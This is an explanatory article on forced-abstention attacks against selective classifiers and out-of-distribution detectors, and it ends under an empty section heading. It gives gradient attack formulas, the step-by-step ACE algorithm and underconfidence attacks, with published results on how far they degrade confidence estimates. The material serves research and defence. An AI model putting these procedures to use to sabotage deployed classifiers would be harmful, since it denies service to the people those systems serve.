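# Forced abstention: adversarial inputs against selective classifiers and out-of-distribution detectors

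## How reject options and novelty detectors work, and how they can be attacked

Forced abstention is an attack on a machine-learning system that can decline to answer. The attacker alters an input that the system would have handled correctly, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the system returns no answer. Selective classifiers and out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are both vulnerable. A selective classifier returns either a label or an abstention (written ⊥ in formulas), depending on how confident the model is. Its ability to abstain is called a reject option. An OOD detector flags inputs that do not resemble the model's training data. Rejected inputs go to a fallback, which may be a person, a slower check, a simpler model or no action at all.

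Engineers add reject options and novelty detectors because an ordinary classifier always produces a label, even for an input it is unlikely to label correctly. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where the classifier handles the easy cases and a person handles the difficult ones.

### Chow's rule

The standard theory of when to abstain comes from Chow (1957), who worked on machines that read printed characters and treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a right label costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. For an input $x$, the best available label is the one with the highest probability $p(y\mid x)$, and answering with it has an expected cost of one minus that probability. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the input. The cheaper choice is therefore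 to reject exactly when

$$1-\max_y p(y\mid x) > c .$$

Under Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $c=0.2$, the system answers only if its best label is at least 80% likely to be right. With two classes and a cost of 1/2 or more, the system never rejects, because the likelier label is right at least half the time. Fixed-cost work on two-class problems therefore assumes a cost between 0 and 1/2, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

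The penalty for abstaining is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself. Instead of setting a penalty, a designer can cap the error rate and answer as many inputs as possible under the cap, or fix the share of inputs to answer and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy: predict the label with the lowest expected loss, and reject when that loss exceeds a threshold, possibly choosing at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold. A confidence score therefore has to rank inputs correctly by risk, but it need not be a true probability. An attacker who can move an input's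 score across the threshold controls whether the input gets an answer.

Chow's rule assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point out that the rule therefore covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the noise inherent in how inputs relate to labels. It leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data near the input. A trained network only estimates the probabilities, and its estimates may be badly wrong where training data is sparse.

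### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier, in the form that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for deep networks, consists of an ordinary classifier $f$, a confidence score $s$ and a rejection threshold $\theta$:

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \bot & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s(x)\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Two numbers measure how well it does. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs that it answers, and selective risk $R$ is the average loss on those answers:

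$$\phi=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On a finite test set both become simple counts. Take ten inputs with these scores:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
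| Label | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |

Without a reject option, the error rate is 2 in 10. A threshold of 0.80 accepts the first eight inputs, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 1/8, or 0.125. Raising the threshold to 0.92 removes every accepted error but reduces coverage to 0.4. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which is the usual way to show how good a confidence score is. At the 0.80 threshold, input 5 is an accepted error, meaning the system returns a wrong label instead of abstaining. The system also rejects input 10 even though its label is correct and no attacker is present.

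Now suppose an attacker pushes the scores of inputs 6, 7 and 8 just below 0.80. The classifier still labels all three correctly, but coverage falls to 0.5, and selective risk rises to 1/5 because the one accepted error is now among fewer answers. With a loss of 0.2 for each rejection, the average loss per input rises from 0.14 to 0.20, the same as it would be with no reject option.

On unattacked data, a classifier can greatly reduce its error rate by declining to answer some inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network with about 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and searched for a threshold that would keep the error rate under 1% with probability 99.9%. The resulting classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Their guarantee depends on later inputs coming from the same distribution as the labelled sample used to set the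 threshold, an assumption that deliberately altered inputs break.

### Confidence and familiarity

Unlike a confidence threshold, an OOD detector separates inputs that come from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) from inputs that come from elsewhere, whether or not the classifier's label is likely to be right. For a cat-and-dog classifier, a blurred photograph that could show either animal is in-distribution but ambiguous. A sharp photograph of a lorry is out-of-distribution, yet the classifier may label it a cat with high confidence. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, which commonly occurs near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which occurs where there was little or no training data.

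In practice the same score often does both jobs. A classifier with $K$ classes computes one raw number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive values that sum to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}} .$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv use the largest softmax probability as their confidence score and call it softmax response. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used it to detect both wrong labels and novel inputs, but warned that the probability is misleading on its own. *Igeood* (2022) attributes this to softmax outputs tending to put most of their weight on one class and to be poorly calibrated. The score is still useful because networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey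 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes from this that a model of $p(y\mid x)$ can serve as a novelty detector without a model of $p(x)$, the distribution of the inputs. When a reject option and a novelty detector use the same score, an attacker can trigger either one by lowering it.

The maximum logit score, or MaxLogit, is the largest logit without normalisation, $s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x)=\max_k z_k$. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it as a baseline for problems with many classes, arguing that the number of classes does not affect an unnormalised logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises MaxLogit for ignoring every class except the top one, and reports that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates familiar from novel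 inputs better. The better choice probably depends on the model and the number of classes.

The two scores also respond to different changes in the logits. Logits of (10, 8, 8) and (5, 3, 3) both give a maximum softmax probability of about 0.79, since softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, while MaxLogit drops from 10 to 5. An attacker has to narrow the top logit's lead over the others to lower the softmax score, but can lower MaxLogit by reducing the top logit without changing its lead.

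### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial example is an input $x'=x+\delta$ in which the attacker has chosen the change $\delta$ to cause a particular failure. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, so that $\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$, and its meaning depends on the norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so on an image with intensities scaled from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon=8/255$ lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large change to a few pixels can have the same norm as a tiny change to all of them.

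The simplest way to find a harmful $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method, which Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, credit to Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, and its gradient with respect to the input shows how a small change in each pixel would affect it. For small changes $\delta_i$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial L/\partial x_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, moving every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss gives the largest increase, about $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial L/\partial x_i|$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so many tiny effects can add up to a large one. The method needs one backward pass through the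 network.

That estimate is accurate only close to $x$, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means clipping each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and keep the best of several runs. If the search fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist. Ruling one out requires a certifier, which tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

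An attacker can turn a gradient attack on a classifier into an attack on the reject option by changing only the objective. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) describes gradient attacks on OOD detectors that follow the gradient of the OOD score instead of that of the classification loss. Stepping against the gradient of a confidence score, $x_t-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))$, moves an input toward rejection, and reversing the sign moves it toward acceptance. A white-box attacker knows the model and can compute these gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most query the model, and often computes gradients on other models instead, relying on the perturbation to work on the target too.

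The usual empirical defence is adversarial training, which fits the network's parameters $w$ to the worst perturbed version of each training example:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L(f_w(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and the optimiser then updates $w$ on the perturbed inputs. This takes a lot of computation, because every attack step requires another pass through the network. The training also targets only the loss in the formula. A network can keep the right label at every point within the budget while its confidence at some of those points drops below the threshold, so the system still returns ⊥ there. Karunanayake and colleagues therefore define robustness of the classifier, $f(x+\delta)=f(x)$, separately from robustness of the OOD detector, which requires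 the detector's decision to stay the same under perturbation.

### Integrity and availability

An attacker can make a selective classifier or an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector accept a bad input or reject a good one. Accepting a bad input is called an accepted error in a classifier and a missed novelty in a detector, which has mistaken an OOD input for a familiar one. If a classifier rejects a good input, the result is a forced abstention. The equivalent error in a detector is a false novelty, where it flags an in-distribution input as OOD.

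Computer security researchers had named these two aims before deep learning. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which used a network intrusion detector as its running example, defined an integrity attack as one that gets intrusions classified as normal traffic. It defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) narrowed the second term by tying it to denial of service, usually through false positives, in which the filter blocks harmless inputs. It suggested that a merchant might want an intrusion filter to block a competitor's customers, and that a spammer might want a mail filter to misfile so much legitimate mail that its user switches it off.

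Their taxonomy also separates causative attacks, which influence the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not. Forced abstention by perturbation is an exploratory availability attack, and in 2010 they wrote that such attacks on learning components were "not common". They suspected that an attacker who wanted to deny service but could not influence the training data had better methods. That was reasonable at the time, but it predates the discovery that imperceptible changes to an image can steer a deep classifier's output. Their analysis also covered only two output classes and left classifiers with an "unsure" label to future work.

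### Who the attacker is

An attacker who alters inputs targets a model that has already been trained and must keep each change within a perturbation budget. In an integrity attack, the attacker can usually alter their own input, such as a spam message. To force abstention on other people's inputs, the attacker needs a way to tamper with them, perhaps between a camera and the model. Without that access, the attacker can submit altered inputs of their own in bulk to overload the reviewers.

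An attacker who poisons the training data can make a system reject an input without altering that input. Barreno and colleagues tested this in 2010 on SpamBayes, a mail filter that sorts messages into spam, legitimate and unsure. Trained on clean inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the filter marked 2.5% of legitimate mail as unsure and almost none as spam. In each attack, 1% of the training inbox consisted of messages filled with words guessed from one legitimate email that the attacker wanted to suppress. When 30% of the words were guessed correctly, the filter marked 65% of the target emails as unsure and 5.2% as spam. When every word was guessed, it marked 14% as unsure and 86% as spam. The weaker attack mostly caused abstentions, so an attacker with only partial knowledge of an email can still do damage through the reject option.

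The system's owner can also be the adversary. This case falls outside the security taxonomy, in which the owner is always the defender. An owner who trains the model and chooses the threshold can make it abstain on selected people, such as certain loan applicants, and present the abstentions as honest uncertainty. The owner doesn't alter the inputs, so no perturbation budget applies. An applicant who receives ⊥ cannot tell from that output alone whether the case was hard or the owner arranged the abstention.

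## Attacks that lower a classifier's confidence

An attacker who wants a wrong label has to move an input across the boundary between two classes. Forcing an abstention usually takes a smaller change, because confidence drops below the rejection threshold before the input reaches the boundary.

### How much change an abstention takes

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows the difference. A two-class classifier gives an image a logit margin of $m=z_1-z_2=3.0$ in favour of the right class, so its confidence is

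$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-3.0}}=0.953 .$$

The system answers only when confidence is at least 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.197$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the margin moves by 200 per unit of pixel change, so shifting every pixel by 1/255 in the worst direction lowers the margin by about 0.78.

| Change to each pixel value | Margin | Top label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.0/255 | Above 2.197 | Right | Right label |
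| 1.0/255 to 3.8/255 | 2.197 to 0 | Right | ⊥ |
| 3.8/255 to 6.6/255 | 0 to −2.197 | Wrong | ⊥ |
| More than 6.6/255 | Below −2.197 | Wrong | Wrong label (accepted error) |

Flipping the label takes nearly four times as much change as forcing an abstention, and an accepted error takes more than six times as much. These ratios depend only on the starting margin and the threshold, because the 200 cancels out. Real networks are not linear, so their ratios will differ. For this image, raising the threshold to 0.95 makes an accepted error harder to cause, requiring a change of 7.6/255, but makes an abstention much easier to force, requiring only 0.07/255.

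An attacker who wants abstentions has to aim for them, because an ordinary attack on accuracy doesn't reliably cause them. Such an attack keeps changing the input after the label has flipped, and with enough budget it makes the model confident in the wrong answer. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested three attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. On most of 16 data sets, the attacks lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions. Entropy, $H(f(x))=-\sum_c f_c(x)\log f_c(x)$, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes, so lower entropy means more confidence.

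### The ACE algorithm

Galil and El-Yaniv designed ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), the first attack that damages a model's confidence estimates without changing its predicted labels. Its inputs are the attacked model $f$, a proxy model $\hat f$ that supplies gradients, a confidence score $\kappa$, an image $x$ with its true label $y$, and a starting step size $\varepsilon$. In the white-box version, the proxy is the attacked model itself.

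1. Compute $\eta=\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\kappa(x,\hat y_f(x)\mid\hat f)\big)$, the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the proxy's confidence in the label that $f$ predicted.
2. If that label is correct, set $\tilde x=x-\varepsilon\eta$ to lower the confidence. If it is wrong, set $\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\eta$ to raise it.
3. Run $f$ on $\tilde x$. If the label has not changed, return $\tilde x$.
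4. If the label has changed, shrink $\varepsilon$ and go back to step 2, using the same direction.
5. If the label still changes after the last permitted attempt, return the original image.

In their experiments, ACE halved the step after each failure and made at most 15 attempts. Suppose ACE attacks the image in the worked example with a starting step of 5/255. That step would flip the label, so ACE halves it to 2.5/255. The margin falls to 1.04 and the confidence to 0.74, and the system abstains. ACE doesn't need to know the threshold, since it takes the largest step in its sequence that preserves the label. It computes the gradient only once, and its authors expected an iterative version to do more damage.

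They tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the black-box tests, the gradients came from ten ResNet50 networks, and the attacker queried the target only for its labels. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), the average selective risk over all possible thresholds, where lower is better. The attack did not change accuracy in any of the tests.

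| Architecture | Accuracy | No attack | Black-box, ε = 0.0005 | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.0005 | White-box, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.437 | 0.457 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.185 | 0.301 | 0.292 | 0.553 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.090 | 0.104 | 0.237 | 0.318 | 0.377 | 0.625 |
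| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.067 | 0.081 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.261 | 0.522 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.081 | 0.094 | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.362 | 0.572 |

A confidence score that ranked predictions at random would have an area equal to the error rate, which is 0.240 for ResNet50. A score that placed every wrong prediction above every right one would have an area of about 0.582. The strongest white-box attack in the table reached 0.555, so it almost completely reversed the ranking. Under the same attack, almost all of EfficientNetB0's 20% most confident predictions were errors.

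The black-box attack hurt ResNet50 far more than the other networks, probably because the proxies shared its architecture. Tests on an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks support this. At ε = 0.005, the area rose from 0.064 to 0.279 with ResNet50 proxies, but only to 0.182 with proxies of other architectures.

On the 0-to-1 scale, a step of 0.005 is about 1.3 intensity levels in an 8-bit image, and a step of 0.0005 is about an eighth of a level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving the image would probably erase the smaller perturbations. To use them, an attacker would have to feed unrounded values directly to the model.

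Other ways of estimating confidence gave limited protection. A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several separately trained networks. In the white-box tests at ε = 0.0005, the area was 0.269 for one ResNet50, 0.155 for an ensemble of five and 0.134 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005 the ensembles lost most of that advantage, and the area for the ensemble of ten rose to 0.511.

MC-dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures the uncertainty of the combined result. With 30 runs of MobileNetV2, the black-box attack at ε = 0.005 produced an area of 0.213, slightly better than the 0.237 for plain softmax. In the white-box setting, attacking the softmax score of a single ordinary run produced 0.623, while attacking the MC-dropout entropy produced 0.588. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that softmax lets the attacker target the distance to the decision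 boundary more directly. The attacker may therefore not need to know which confidence score the system uses.

ACE also worked against SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns which inputs to reject. These tests used CIFAR-10 and were white-box only. With a ResNet18 backbone, SelectiveNet answered 64.8% of the test images and got 0.12% of those wrong. ACE at ε = 0.005 raised that error rate to 7.96% at the same coverage. The network's error rate over all images was only 5.17%, so using the selector was then worse than accepting every image. The accepted errors made up 5.16% of all images (7.96% of 64.8%), so the selector accepted nearly every mistake the network made. With a VGG16 backbone and 77.8% coverage, the error rate rose from 0.67% to 8.29%.

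### What the area under the curve leaves out

AURC cannot show how much of ACE's damage consists of forced abstentions. For example, a system with a confidence threshold of 0.80 might make four correct predictions with confidence near 0.95 and one wrong prediction at 0.60. If an attacker lowers the confidence of the four correct predictions to about 0.55, the system abstains on all five inputs and makes no errors. If the attacker instead raises the confidence of the wrong prediction to 0.99, the system answers all five inputs, one of them wrongly. Both attacks rank the wrong prediction above the correct ones, so both raise AURC from 0.04 to 0.457.

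The SelectiveNet figures have a related limitation because they hold coverage fixed, so each additional accepted error displaces one correct answer. If an operator had set the threshold before the attack, coverage would change. To measure forced abstention directly, an experimenter would fix the threshold on clean data and count the correct, accepted answers that the attack pushes below it.

ACE also needs the true label of every image, because the label determines whether to lower or raise the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks, but suggest that an attacker could estimate the labels with another accurate model. Some attackers may not need the true labels. For example, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise its model's confidence in every approval and lower it for every refusal.

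### Lowering confidence without labels

An attacker who only wants abstentions can lower the model's confidence on every input and doesn't need to know which predictions are right. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, called this an underconfidence attack. For an uncertainty measure $\mathcal U$, such as entropy, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

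$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<\varepsilon}\ \mathcal U(x+\delta).$$

Minimising the same quantity gives an overconfidence attack. Ledda and colleagues classify underconfidence attacks as threats to availability and overconfidence attacks as threats to integrity. Their example is a doctor who uses a model's uncertainty to decide which tumour images need closer inspection. Raising the uncertainty on every image would create unnecessary work. If the system uses a fixed threshold, the attack will also make it reject many of its mistakes, so the error rate among the remaining answers may not rise. Someone monitoring only that error rate could miss the attack.

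The 2023 experiments covered only overconfidence attacks and left underconfidence attacks to future work. An ensemble of five networks was the least robust method tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE results had shown ensembles to be more resilient than a single network. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so it is unclear which method of estimating uncertainty resists manipulation best.

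Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, built and tested an underconfidence attack. If the model predicts class $k$ and assigns probability $\hat p_j$ to class $j$, the attack minimises

$$\hat p_k(\tilde x)-\max_{j\ne k}\hat p_j(\tilde x)$$

while keeping $k$ as the predicted label. It repeatedly proposes a change and keeps it only if the gap shrinks and the label stays the same. The search stops when the gap is below 0.01 or the attempts run out. Nothing in the procedure requires the true label. The black-box version does need access to the model's probabilities, however, while black-box ACE needs only its labels.

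The black-box attack lowered average confidence on three image datasets without changing accuracy. In the table, ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that uses attention instead of convolution.

| Data set | Model | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | ResNet | 0.916 | 0.465 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 0.882 | 0.404 | 119 |
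| Caltech-101 (objects) | ResNet | 0.936 | 0.605 | 334 |
| Caltech-101 | ViT | 0.825 | 0.536 | 326 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | ResNet | 0.980 | 0.591 | 198 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 0.922 | 0.498 | 170 |

Obadinma and colleagues did not apply a rejection threshold, but an average confidence of 0.465 implies that at least 48% of the images have confidence below 0.9. That share includes wrong predictions and images that were below 0.9 before the attack, so it is not a count of forced abstentions. The researchers also used larger perturbations than ACE in many cases, and they treat ε = 0.05 as a low level of noise, although it is nearly 13/255.

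Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from CIFAR-100 images at about 90% confidence, the attacker needed 8.5 queries on average to lower ResNet's confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. For ViT, the attacker needed 20 and 884. Some of this difference comes from the softmax scale. With two classes, going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes the logit margin by 0.81, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes it by 2.40. Starting from 80% confidence, the attacker needed 6.5 queries to lower ResNet's confidence and 9.8 to raise it, about the ratio that the change in margin predicts. Raising ViT's confidence still took more than six times as many queries as lowering it, which the scale does not fully explain.

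The attacks partly transferred between models. White-box perturbations computed on ViT lowered ResNet's average confidence from 0.916 to 0.729. Attacks on an ensemble that averaged the two networks lowered its confidence from 0.920 to 0.637. An attacker without access to the exact model can therefore still lower its confidence, although by less than with direct access.

Adversarial-example detectors also performed worse on confidence attacks. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors on CIFAR-100 against a standard black-box attack and its underconfidence version. AUROCs were 0.90 to 1.00 for the standard attack and 0.54 to 0.90 for the underconfidence version. The detectors did better on white-box attacks against the traffic-sign model, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95. Smaller movements toward the decision boundary probably leave less evidence than movements across it, but they aren't always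 hard to detect.

Later work extended these attacks to Bayesian models, which average predictions over many plausible settings of their parameters. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose a complete target distribution $\pi_A(y)$ for the model's output. The attack then looks for an input $x'$ within the budget that minimises

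$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\Vert\,\pi(y\mid x',\mathcal D)\big),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and $\mathcal D$ is the training data. Choosing a target with equal probability for every class turns this into an underconfidence attack. The difficulty is that the gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the model's parameters, and estimating both averages from a finite sample biases the result. Arce and colleagues correct the bias by combining estimates from samples of different sizes. Averaging over parameters therefore makes the attack more expensive to compute but does not prevent it.

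### The uncertainty span

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, proposed a measure that covers both directions of attack. The uncertainty span of an input is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce within the budget:

$$\mathrm{span}(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}H(f(x+\delta))-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}H(f(x+\delta)).$$

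The underconfidence attack maximizes the entropy of the classifier's output, which pushes it toward equal probabilities for all classes. The overconfidence attack minimizes entropy, which pushes the output toward certainty in the predicted class. Neither attack needs true labels. The paper's printed formulas for the two attacks appear to have the maximum and minimum swapped.

The paper, which its authors revised in 2025, argues that ordinary adversarial training already protects against both attacks. Its theorem covers two classes and assumes unlimited data. Let $z$ be the true probability of class A for some input and $\alpha$ the probability that the model assigns to it. Standard training reaches its lowest loss at $\alpha=z$. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of the correct class by up to $\beta$, so the loss becomes

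$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1)$. Rearranging this as $\alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)(z-\tfrac12)$ shows that adversarial training pulls every prediction toward 1/2. With $z=0.95$ and $\beta=0.2$, the model's confidence is 0.77. According to the theorem, an adversarially trained classifier's entropy is at least as high as a standard classifier's on every input.

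The theorem concerns entropy on clean inputs and does not bound the span. The paper connects the two with two informal arguments. The first is that an overconfidence attack has to reduce entropy by more if the entropy starts out higher. The second is that, with two classes, an underconfidence attack reaches maximum entropy only at the decision boundary, and adversarial training keeps inputs from reaching it. The second argument is weak for a classifier with a reject option, because an attacker can push confidence below the rejection threshold without reaching the boundary.

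Ledda and colleagues measured the span on 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. They used 8,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and ran 150 steps of projected gradient descent, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows selected results. Robust accuracy is accuracy under attacks on the label, and the underconfidence column shows how far confidence fell below accuracy on clean images.

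| Data set and architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Underconfidence | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.39 | 0.335 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (decoupled loss) | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.32 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.27 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.09 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (boundary dynamics) | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.15 | 0.920 |
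| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 0.16 | 1.348 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 0.06 | 2.272 |

The largest possible entropy is 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with 1,000, so these attacks moved entropy across roughly 15% to 40% of its range on average. One CIFAR-10 model had a span of 0.149, but the study marks this as unreliable because the model's design interferes with gradient attacks. A stronger search could find wider spans for the other models too.

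### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

All 23 models were adversarially trained, so the experiment has no undefended models for comparison. It shows that some robust models have smaller spans than others, but not how much of that protection comes from adversarial training.

Low confidence on clean images may also explain part of the result. Excluding the unreliable model, the five CIFAR-10 models with the smallest spans were also the five most underconfident. Four of them had the highest robust accuracy in the group, which fits the paper's argument. The fifth, the ResNet-18 in the table, ranked 13th of 15 for robust accuracy but had the smallest reliable span. Ledda and colleagues note that high-entropy models may do well on their measure.

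A small span does not necessarily make a reject option harder to attack. In the two-class example, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 can move the margin between about 1.43 and 4.57, a span of 0.43. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the span to about 0.02, but to keep answering the same inputs, the operator would have to lower the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.555. The attacker can then force an abstention on the same image with the same perturbation, because the attack depends on how far the score can move relative to its distance from the threshold.

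If the threshold stays at 0.9 instead, the system abstains on many clean images. The WideResNet with a decoupled loss was right on 92% of clean images, but its average confidence was only about 60%, so at least a third of its clean predictions must fall below 0.9. Higher initial entropy leaves fewer abstentions for an attacker to force in this case because the system already abstains on those images.

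Direct comparisons with undefended models give mixed results. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNetB0 trained with AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve image recognition. Under white-box ACE at ε = 0.0005, its AURC was 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary network. At ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the AdvProp network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 0.570 against 0.553. They concluded that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection, which seems too strong for the smaller budget, where AdvProp halved the AURC.

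Obadinma and colleagues compared defences against an attack that, like ACE, lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, adversarial training reduced this error under attack from 0.606 to 0.431, but clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 79.0%. On traffic signs, the error fell further, from 0.419 to 0.160, and accuracy dropped by only one percentage point. Adversarial training that used their own confidence attacks did worse than the ordinary kind on both datasets.

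They also tested three leading RobustBench models on CIFAR-100. The attack raised the calibration error of one from 0.137 to 0.248 and changed the other two by less than 0.03. These models resisted the attack well, but they were poorly calibrated before it, and the one with 0.137 had a clean accuracy of only 69.0%. The most effective defence overall was compression scaling, which maps low confidence scores to higher ones. If the mapping preserves the order of the scores, a selective classifier could get the same result by lowering its threshold, so better calibration under attack wouldn't improve its choice of which inputs to reject.

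*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that, under attacks aimed at entropy, an adversarially trained model had lower accuracy than the undefended one at every perturbation size and assigned less probability to the correct labels. The paper suggests that the attacks exploited weaknesses in the model's calibration that standard attacks had not exposed. This single comparison did not involve a rejection threshold, but it is evidence against treating adversarial training as a general defence against attacks on confidence.

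More recent results for selective classification still come mainly from attacks that try to change the predicted label. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 54.4%, and AURC rose from 0.034 to 0.236. Random ranking would have given an AURC of about 0.456 under attack, so the model's confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones. An attacker trying to force abstentions would target the confidence score instead, and could lower it without causing any label errors.

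## Attacks that make familiar inputs look novel

An attacker can also force an abstention by making an OOD detector reject a familiar input, an error called a false novelty. Unlike ACE, this attack doesn't have to preserve the predicted label, because nobody sees the label of a rejected input. The opposite attack makes an unfamiliar input look familiar, which causes a missed novelty.

### Why raising a score may be easier than lowering one

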